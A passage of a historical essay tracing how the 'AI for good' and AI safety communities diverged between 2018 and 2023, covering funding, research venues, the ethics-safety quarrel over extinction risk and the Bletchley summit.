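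AI-for-good workshops made room for critics. In 2019, Luke Stark, a scholar of technology ethics, gave a keynote called *AI for Whose Social Good?* at one such workshop. The workshop where Green spoke included a panel that invited dissent about who defines social good.

### What community organisations got out of it

Green's examples were mostly American, and he had chosen them to support his argument. Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, gathered more systematic evidence from the organisations that AI projects were supposed to help. Between August and October 2023 they interviewed 16 people from charities, international bodies and government services about 14 projects, on subjects from farming to refugees. The interviewees worked in countries including India, Kenya, Chile and Colombia.

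Many of them had expected a tool they could use. Only two of the 14 projects produced one that went into service: a chatbot that answers farmers' questions and a platform that helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections. The misinformation platform used a simple linear regression.

Funders shaped the projects from the start. One organisation proposed several ideas to a technology company, which picked one that was not the organisation's priority. The grant paid for three months of help from a student team, who published a paper about a model the organisation never used. Another project, which tried to track bees in Indian cities with computer vision, had one year of funding for a task that needed much longer. An interviewee who worked with Indigenous communities wanted to know how many people were using the language model, but the university partner produced publications.

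Academic incentives explain part of this. A paper is a good result for a safety researcher whose readers are other safety researchers, but it doesn't give a charity software that its staff can run. University teams working on AI for good also treated papers as the end result, although their intended users were outside the university.

Some influence was also less visible. The same interviewee, whose organisation held the data and the community's trust, wondered whether to let the university lead a grant application because universities usually won. Others said they had lowered their expectations as the work went on and had come to value what they had learned or the publicity.

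The study is small, and only 14 of the 50 organisations that the researchers first contacted replied. The researchers found projects through English-language websites and reports, which probably favoured well-funded and successful ones, so the true proportion may be lower than two in 14. But some of the projects were still running, and some of the organisations had never expected a finished tool. Lin and colleagues didn't interview the funders, the AI teams or the farmers and refugees, who might have given different accounts.

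### Replies and reforms

The interviewees mostly wanted better projects rather than fewer. They asked technology teams to consult them before choosing a problem, share the leadership and train their staff to maintain the result. Both projects that reached users met all three conditions, but two projects are too few to show which condition mattered. Lin and colleagues add that funders should fund projects for longer and let community organisations help decide what counts as success. They cite one project on killings of women that turned down large grants early on to build relationships with its partners first.

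Some practitioners had identified a similar problem but preferred a different solution. *Open Platforms for Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) accepts that the movement had produced a large number of "one-off demonstrations" and proposes shared platforms, because many projects follow common patterns. Such platforms would save a small charity from commissioning everything from scratch, but they would also mean starting from the tool, which is what the interviewees complained about.

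AI4D responded by giving the grants to African institutions and letting them choose the problems, which addresses much of the criticism. Its laboratories and policy hubs also give local researchers a better chance of maintaining what they build. The funders still have influence, since Canada and Sweden set the themes. Smith and Neupane acknowledged in 2018 that their view of AI came from inside a research funder in a rich country.

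The criticism has continued. Before the 2026 AI summit in India, the AI Now Institute interviewed Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin and had served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. In the institute's *AI for Good*, Birhane argues that the phrase "AI for good" puts a shiny veneer on bad data, exploitative practices and weak evidence.

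## 2018 to 2022: AI safety builds its own venues and careers

While development agencies were funding laboratories and policy hubs in Africa, people worried about advanced AI were building a career path. By 2022 a computer science student could join a campus group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follow the arguments on web forums, and then take a job at a technology company, believing this was the best way to help. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton begin *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) with a hypothetical student much like this one, whose route they thought was real.

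They use "epistemic community" to mean a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, had merged into one such community. Its members recruited newcomers through many of the same channels they used to share research, so each activity strengthened the other.

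### How Ahmed and colleagues studied the field

The work was closer to anthropology than to a survey. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the reason for it was the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, had set up in 2022. Ahmed wanted to know what a rush of money would do to a small, close-knit group with members in influential places.

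Ahmed recalls on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team started by looking at the fund. They then examined four parts of the community: online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton CITP describes a companion project on the daily work of alignment specialists.

This method can show how a group works, but not that AI safety is more closed than other fields, because the team deliberately did not study parallel communities. The team also started from an effective altruist's fund, which made them likely to find effective altruists. Ahmed had worked among the field's critics at the AI Now Institute, the AI ethics centre in New York. The study's description may still be right, but its peer reviewers were fairly sympathetic, because it appeared in a journal issue on AI and power whose contributors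 reviewed one another's papers.

### Advice, forecasts, papers and prizes

The best example of career advice came from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation named after the length of a working life. It ranked problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, the same tests that Holden Karnofsky had applied at Open Philanthropy, and ran a job board that listed jobs at AI companies. Ahmed objects that the argument from neglectedness no longer held by 2024, because a great deal of money was then going into safety. In earlier years, the argument had steered both careers and grants away from AI for good.

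The Long-Term Future Fund, a small effective altruist fund, made grants for AI safety. The median grant was $25,000, which suited individuals who wanted to retrain, change careers or do research on their own.

Forecasting mattered for career choice because someone who expects human-level AI in ten years should probably act differently from someone who expects it in eighty. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, to estimate various dangers to humanity and try to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument did little to close the gap.

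The research papers tried to turn the fear of machines with the wrong goals into mathematics. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, single out one approach, which treats alignment as a problem of inferring what people want. In the best-known version, from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, a person and a robot play a game as partners:

1. Both of them score points according to how well things turn out for the person.
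2. Only the person knows what counts as a good outcome.
3. The robot therefore has to work out its goal by watching what the person does.

A robot like this has some reason to ask questions and accept correction, because it accounts for the possibility that it has misunderstood. This partly addresses Russell's own warning in Geneva about King Midas.

Andrus and colleagues objected that formal work of this type often assumes perfectly rational agents. That assumption matters in cases like that of Roland Daniel Sarikikya, the Tanzanian farmer who used to rely on the farm-supply shop's advice. A robot that treated his purchases as evidence of what he wanted would have learned the shop's preferences instead of his.

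In 2022 the Future Fund published its AI forecasts and ran a prize competition, offering $500,000 for analysis that persuaded it to move any of them past a set threshold. It estimated a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and would pay for an entry that lowered that estimate to 10% or raised it to 45%. It also estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, loss of control would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future, with thresholds at 7% and 35%. Entrants could post or link their work on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum, or publish it elsewhere.

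FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund closed. Open Philanthropy launched a similar contest in March 2023 and received 135 entries. It also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the tournament, although the superforecasters' estimates weakened the case for giving the danger a high priority.

It is hard to call the AI safety community closed when its funders pay for disagreement on this scale. But the funders also chose the questions, which were about when AGI would come and how likely it was to end badly, so an expert on Kenyan agriculture could have had a lot to say about AI but nothing that fit the contest.

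### Why safety researchers didn't wait for journals

Ahmed's complaint about the forums is that people put up research without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they feel that time is short. Most safety researchers who defend the practice are answering the general charge of insularity rather than Ahmed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* collects their reasons. (The outlet's main funder is Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself.)

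Speed is the main reason AI safety researchers post papers online before peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, because reviewers are overworked and unpaid and sometimes have a chatbot do the review. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds post papers before review, and Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI points out that people have usually seen the big papers by the time a conference meets.

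These are decent reasons, but people also give others. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities had told him they avoided mainstream venues because everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Only the last reason relates to urgency. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers from safety kept rediscovering existing methods.

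Some effective altruists agreed with the critics. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions*, a post on their own forum, argued that nearly every discipline had settled on peer review, that governments relied on it where they could, and that the forum's readers were unlikely to have designed something better. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up Ahmed and colleagues' worry about an intellectual monoculture and proposes formal rules, such as requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, so that outsiders can check the community's claims.

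The evidence for a monoculture is mixed. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) drew on interviews with 17 safety experts, and McLean found more opposition than expected to the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. The sample is small, and a group can share forums, funders and friends while disagreeing about a lot. Ahmed and colleagues' claim of a single community seems more accurate about its institutions than its opinions.

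The argument from speed also depends on a forecast. A three-month delay is long for somebody who thinks AGI may be two years away, but short in farming, where a randomised trial of an advice service has to wait for several harvests. So the two communities' standards of evidence differed partly because they had different beliefs about how far AI would go, and how soon.

### Workshops, forums and company papers

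Safety results appeared in three main places, of which the forums were the quickest. LessWrong was open to newcomers, but the Alignment Forum admitted authors only after existing members trusted them, usually because of good posts on LessWrong. Moderators said working on alignment professionally wasn't enough to qualify.

Company researchers also published papers, some of which had influence far beyond the field. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* credits OpenAI with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed the method, and it became a standard part of training chatbots, including those that development projects later adapted. An idea could therefore pass from AI safety to AI for good through a product, without anyone from the two communities meeting.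 Companies published fairly freely until about 2022, when, according to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could release.

The third venue was the workshops and panels that safety researchers held at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three of the largest AI conferences. Andrus and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was "no independent conference for this field". Laboratories such as OpenAI and Russell's Berkeley centre also hosted regular invited talks.

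Other people who cared about AI's effects on society had been founding conferences of their own. Deepak P. lists four:

| Conference | First held | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 2018 | Fairness, accountability and transparency |
| AIES | 2018 | AI, ethics and society |
| EAAMO | 2021 | Equity and access in algorithms |
| GoodIT | 2021 | Information technology for social good |

The lack of an AI safety conference in 2021 does not by itself reflect badly on the field. FAccT grew out of a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and AI safety may have been at an earlier stage of the same process. The field's members could also already reach each other online within hours, which made a conference less urgent.

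Outsiders could reach the AI-for-good community much more easily than the safety community. A researcher in Nairobi with a paper on clinic schedules could submit it to GoodIT and have it reviewed by strangers. The same researcher needed a place in a workshop for machine-learning specialists or a reputation on a forum to put a question to the safety community. Researchers in AI ethics and AI for good also disagreed with each other, as Ben Green's criticisms show, but they had related conferences where critics of AI for good could make their case in person.

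### Staff and money

By one estimate, about 400 people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2022, about 300 of them on technical research. The same estimator put the 2025 total at about 1,100, split almost evenly between technical work and fields such as policy. Both numbers are rough. The 2025 count lists ten people at Russell's Berkeley centre, but a member of the centre put the number at about 18. It also includes the AI Now Institute, where many people would be surprised to be counted. Even so, in a field with a few hundred full-time workers, most people could easily have known each other.

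Open Philanthropy paid for much of the growth. Its annual grants for technical safety rose from about $1 million in 2015 to about $82 million in 2021. The totals fluctuated because a single grant could dominate a year, as $30 million for OpenAI did in 2017. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund briefly became a second large donor, giving about $32 million to AI safety between February and August, twice AI4D Africa's starting budget. After FTX went bankrupt, many recipients of the fund's later grants had to return the money.

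AI for good was at least as well funded overall as AI safety, but companies such as Microsoft gave much of their support as computing and technical help. Safety donors mostly paid salaries, which allowed people to work on safety full-time.

The *Overview* estimates who paid for safety research in 2024:

| Source | Estimate for 2024 | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook |
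| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype |
| US National Science Foundation | $10 million | Taxpayers, with a contribution from Open Philanthropy |
| OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | $9.9 million | OpenAI |
| Future of Life Institute | $5 million | Private donations |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | Individual donors and other funds |
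| AI Safety Fund | $3 million | An industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Others | $2.5 million | Various |
| Total | $111.2 million | |

Open Philanthropy therefore supplied about 57% of the total. It also provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 and $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation announced for 2023 and 2024. A young researcher who applied to several funders might in effect have been relying on the same donor each time.

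The table leaves out companies' own safety teams, which the *Overview* estimates at around $32 million a year, with a wide margin of error. It also omits government institutes. Government money became important from 2023, when Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that grew into its AI safety institute. Canada and Australia later set aside about $36 million and $20 million for institutes of their own. Before 2023, development ministries and safety researchers had rarely shared a funder.

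Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown even faster since. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its 2024 figure is far higher than the *Overview*'s, probably because it covers more kinds of work, so the two series shouldn't be combined. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so roughly a third went to AI safety. The funder still supported global health under worldview diversification, but its giving had shifted substantially toward AI safety.

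### Proposals to join the near term and the long term

Several researchers saw the separation forming and argued against it. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote *Reconciliation between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) about a dispute between "presentists", who wanted attention to go to existing AI, and "futurists", who wanted it to go to much more powerful future systems. He thought the two groups were on the same side, and that the important division was between people who develop AI to benefit society and people who develop it out of intellectual interest. He argued that presentists and futurists could work together on professional norms, policy, and technical research to make any AI more beneficial. He advised them to emphasise near-term AI, because more researchers and officials cared about it.

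Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led research centres at Cambridge, argued in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019) that separating these concerns was a mistake because they are connected. Rules and institutions made for today's systems are likely to shape how governments handle stronger ones.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone preferred to take the distinction apart. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), a paper for the AIES conference, they argued that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate questions:

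- Capabilities: is the research about existing AI or much more advanced AI?
- Impacts: is it about immediate effects or effects far in the future?
- Certainty: are the problems well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does it cover harms of every size or mainly the very largest?

KilimoAI would fall at the "near" end of all four dimensions. An economist, by contrast, might ask whether ordinary automation could close off the factory jobs through which poor countries have traditionally grown richer. That question concerns existing AI, effects over decades, considerable uncertainty and an enormous possible loss. It doesn't fit naturally in either community, but Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme has a place for it.

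In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas called for cooperation without agreement on fundamentals. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. This approach would suit development work well. A health ministry might want independent testing of a chatbot because the chatbot makes mistakes in Swahili, and a safety researcher with a different view of the future might want the same testing because it could also reveal dangerous abilities.

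Andrus and colleagues came closest to the practical concerns of AI for good. They compared safety with research on fairness and on human control of machines, found the three poorly connected, and proposed that graduate students in AI get "clinical" training on real problems in the public interest. Students working for actual clients would learn early that mathematics is only part of the job, a point Russell had made at the Geneva summit.

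None of these proposals included the development field in the reconciliation. They mostly used "near term" to mean bias, privacy and accountability, the subjects of AI ethics. Baum's category of people who want AI to benefit society would certainly include Neema Mduma's team, but he was writing about a dispute among AI experts, and her field wasn't part of it. I suspect that fully explains the omission.

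 AI for good and AI safety had no public quarrel, so nobody thought they needed a peace plan.

The proposals had little practical effect. They gave later writers a vocabulary, and people still argue about whether to bridge communities, worldviews or particular problems. They were journal articles and conference papers without budgets, and the career advice, small grants and job boards did not change. Within two years the dispute between ethics and safety had become louder, and studies of co-authorship in 2025 found few links between the two.

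## 2023: public quarrels, and one summit with two programmes

In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just taken a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, told an audience in Austin that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks Aaronson was exaggerating, though less than one might wish (*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, 2024). A couple of weeks after the talk OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the spring the two communities were arguing in the newspapers.

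### The pause letter and the reply

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

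The first reference in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell that criticised large language models. The four replied within days, and Coldewey (2023) quotes them at length in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*. They called the letter's risks hypothetical and said companies had already exploited workers, taken data without permission and gathered power into fewer hands. They also didn't think the speed of the race was the main question, since companies had chosen to race for profit and regulators could make them choose differently. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

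On practical measures the two sides were fairly close. The institute wanted watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm. Gebru and her co-authors wanted people to know when they were looking at synthetic media, and wanted companies to be accountable for what their products did. Lawmakers could have adopted both measures without deciding whether machines would ever have minds. But Gebru and her co-authors also wanted companies to disclose their training data, and they saw no use in worrying about "powerful digital minds".

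On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Bengio had told the Geneva summit in 2017 that human-level AI was "very, very far" away. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who had advised UN agencies in Geneva that year on how to do useful work for the poor, also signed.

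In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In their press release, they also called it crucial to address the harms that people already felt. The sentence itself did not mention those harms, and critics mostly responded to the sentence. A *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* later answered it.

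Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collected each side's complaints about the other, while warning that both "sides" were partly caricatures. Ethics researchers described the safety community as a cloistered group of highly educated, fairly affluent white men whose warnings helped the companies doing the damage to recruit students. Some ethics researchers had suffered professionally for raising the harms of algorithms, often at the hands of companies that now backed, or claimed to back, the safety community's concerns. Safety researchers complained that they were met with ridicule instead of arguments, and that work on biased algorithms might amount to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

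Much of this follows from a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers think people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues argue that the two groups also have different values. Safety researchers tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off.

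### Is long-term thinking an ideology?

Gebru and her co-authors called longtermism a "dangerous ideology". In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they linked the Future of Life Institute to a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later extended the argument, grouping transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the goal of building AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. It argues that the tradition's discriminatory attitudes survived among the people building AGI, and that the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them escape accountability.

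Parts of the history are right. The Singularity Institute began by trying to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, and the first major project of Bostrom's institute was on human enhancement. But an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Bristow and colleagues also report that researchers inside and outside the safety community have replied that the acronym combines distinct ideas as if they were one, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

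Häggström also replies that the case for safety doesn't need longtermism. If AI might kill people who are alive today, we don't need to care about the distant future to want to prevent it. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament support this. In a world of eight billion people, even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about 30 million expected deaths, and the AI experts' 3% comes to 240 million. Most critics reject these forecasts, but that is a dispute about evidence. Häggström used to make the longtermist argument in public and now thinks it is unnecessary.

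He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton selectively. Hinton had said that superintelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the second part.

Häggström does concede to Torres that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement and went on racing, which is roughly what you would expect if talk of safety were cover. This seems a better criticism than the one about eugenics, because it concerns what people did. His suggestion that ethicists dismiss the risk of extinction because of habit and left-wing politics is weaker. He admits that it is speculative, and it has the same fault as the argument from ancestry.

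### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction charge concerns what readers worry about, what officials spend their time on, where students work and what funders support. There is good evidence only about readers' worries.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a paid survey site, balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

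Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. All participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter.

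The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
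| Immediate harms would matter (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. They didn't reliably make people less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and in Study 1 they increased those worries. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

Only the −0.42 result looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The positive findings are also less solid than the paper's title suggests. In the third study, which used a ten-point scale for what AI can cause, the effect on catastrophe was no longer significant after correction. Hoes and Gilardi also acknowledge that the "can cause" question in Study 1 mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about the two separately afterwards.

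The bigger limit is that people can rate every danger highly, while a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with one budget has to choose. None of the outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi list required people to choose between two uses of the same money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise takes their result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

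Häggström sets out what the answer for institutions would depend on. Call the resources for safety *A*, those for ethics *B*, and the total *C*. Suppose that a gain for safety enlarges the total by *k* times that gain. Then

$$\Delta B = \Delta C - \Delta A = (k-1)\,\Delta A$$

If the total is fixed, *k* is zero and ethics loses as much as safety gains. If interest in safety attracts enough new money and attention to the whole subject, *k* is greater than one and ethics gains too. Häggström cites a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald, who looked at several measures of attention and resources and found that ethics gained substantially during the rest of that year.

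*k* is hard to measure in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT could explain both the investment in AI and the fear of it. ChatGPT could also explain why funding for ethics and safety rose together. Grunewald's evidence makes a large loss for ethics unlikely, but it can't show that the open letters helped.

### Where the development agencies were

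This was a quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, and development agencies seem to have stayed out of it. The nearest thing to a contribution was a response to the pause letter on Twitter by François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, according to The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future*. Seven months later he endorsed a new phase of AI4D, but his department handled industry, not aid.

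AI-for-Good practitioners had some reason to keep quiet. The Future of Life Institute had explained that it didn't want to pause AI in general, and a program that recognises maize diseases is far less powerful than GPT-4. The critics' best-known examples, such as police use of face recognition and doorbell cameras, were American.

Development work also doesn't belong entirely to one side of the argument about values. A malaria charity that counts lives saved per dollar reasons much like a safety funder, while a programme focused on people who have been left out has more in common with AI ethics. But the agencies had a stake in the outcome, because chatbots for farmers and patients would soon run on large general-purpose models and be affected by disclosure rules and safety tests.

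### Bletchley Park and three sums of money

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and I. J. Good had worked as codebreakers. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. During those two days, three sets of funders announced large sums for AI, each for a different purpose.

| | AI Safety Institute | AI for development | Foundations' pledge |
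|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | £100 million to start | £80 million over five years | More than $200 million (about £160 million) |
| Funders | British government | Britain (£38 million), Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and others | Ten US foundations |
| In charge | Britain's science department | Several partners; Canada's IDRC and Britain's Foreign Office ran more than half | Each foundation, with a network to coordinate them |
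| Main work | Testing advanced models | AI research, skills and policy in Africa | Rights, workers, democracy and accountability |

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Britain had set up that April. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for its first tests: help with weapons and cyberattacks, effects on society such as discrimination, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the taskforce, stayed on as chair. The government also promised to continue the taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade if the need remained, so its commitment was larger than the £100 million. David Krueger, who had written about why safety researchers avoided mainstream venues, spent six months helping to set up the institute, according to a later report by the institute.

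The taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in public services. When it became the institute, that job stayed with the science department. Britain therefore separated safety from useful applications within a single ministry, for the administrative reason that the institute needed a clear purpose.

The development money had very different targets. The UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) promised at least eight responsible AI laboratories at African universities, tools for 700 million speakers of 46 African languages, and help for at least ten countries to write sound rules. IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023) describes the largest part of this funding, a partnership with the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office worth nearly CAD 70 million. The partnership built on IDRC's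 existing programme with Sweden and started the second phase of AI4D.

Vice President Harris announced the pledge in London on behalf of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Open Society and Omidyar Network, an earlier backer of DataKind. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists five aims: protecting democracy and rights, encouraging innovation in the public interest, helping workers, making AI companies accountable, and supporting international rules.

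The second aim sounds like AI for good, but the examples in the MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* are mostly about teaching policymakers, reforming computer science courses and training people in ethical design. The foundations also described much of this work as ongoing and built on years of investment, so it's hard to tell how much of the $200 million was new. In October 2025, ten foundations, again including MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025).

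The three programmes shared some stated aims. The British institute defined AI safety as preventing many kinds of harm, including social and economic harm, which is close to the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended. In Omidyar Network's announcement, the network's Michele Lawrence Jawando hoped to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms". Alongside the pledge, Harris announced an American safety institute that would work on discrimination and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities.

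But the launch documents show no shared staff or joint project. The institute planned to examine the most advanced models, and narrower systems only if they could do great harm. It offered to share results, where this was safe, with other countries where companies would release those models. That would include Kenya and Nigeria, whose regulators AI4D might be training. An obvious joint project would have been to teach those regulators to read the institute's test results, or to run the tests in Swahili. A small part of either programme's budget could have paid for it.

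People at the summit could easily miss one of the three. Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, a report by someone who had worked on responsible AI for years and chaired a roundtable at the summit, covers the safety institutes and the foundations' pledge, which it calls "crucial". It doesn't mention the £80 million for development, although the Partnership counted AI for social good among its founding subjects.

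The British press release on the development money quoted nine ministers, officials and executives, none of whom mentioned extinction or the open letters. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, wanted Africans to produce AI as well as consume it. Bosun Tijani of Nigeria wanted his country to take part in creating value from it. Eliud Owallo of Kenya mentioned preparing for risks, but also hoped that poor countries wouldn't be left behind. The speakers mostly worried about getting too little AI, or getting it only from elsewhere.

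### One declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among them, and the press release on development mentioned a minister from each.

The governments begin the declaration with AI's promise for health, education, food security and the Sustainable Development Goals. They then call fairness, bias and privacy critically important issues, and warn that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or accidental. Development and catastrophe had both come up at the 2017 Geneva summit, but the warnings there came from individual speakers, whereas here governments signed a text that covered both.

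In the Bletchley Declaration, governments committed themselves to much less on development than on the most advanced models. They "welcome development-orientated approaches" to help poor countries, but they "resolve" to support an international network of scientific research on the most advanced models. They also set an agenda for understanding the risks of those models and developing policies to deal with them, but set no agenda for development.

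The declaration connects the two subjects mainly through the claim that safety research will help everyone enjoy AI's benefits. The summit's fifth and last objective, to show how safe development would "enable AI to be used for good globally", made the same claim. The claim is partly reasonable, since a disaster would harm the poor too. But it suggests that specialists first make AI safe and others then distribute it, which gives little opportunity to ask whether a model that passes its tests in English is safe to use in a Kenyan clinic.

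The discussions were somewhat better. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records worries that poor countries would feel AI's effects without having the means to build it, and that biased data would add to the damage. Many participants called for more work on "AI for Good", including the UN programme of that name. They also agreed that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were compatible, a point ethics and safety researchers had been disputing since March.

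### Was "safety" crowding out social good?

A few months later Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, argued that the word "safety" was shifting discussion away from social good. He wrote that governments and companies had adopted the word with little academic involvement, and that they meant something narrower by it than AI scholars had meant by "social good".

Deepak P. gives the example of a job applicant whom a program rejects for reasons that closely follow her race or sex. The program works as designed, so ordinary software testing finds no fault, and no hacker has interfered with it. The rejection is still wrong, but somebody has to notice it, and the applicant can't prove discrimination if nobody tells her why she was rejected. A company could therefore call the program safe and keep using it. He thinks the remedy is openness about the code and data, the program's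 goal, and the reasons for each decision. The American order he discusses only required companies to share safety results with the government.

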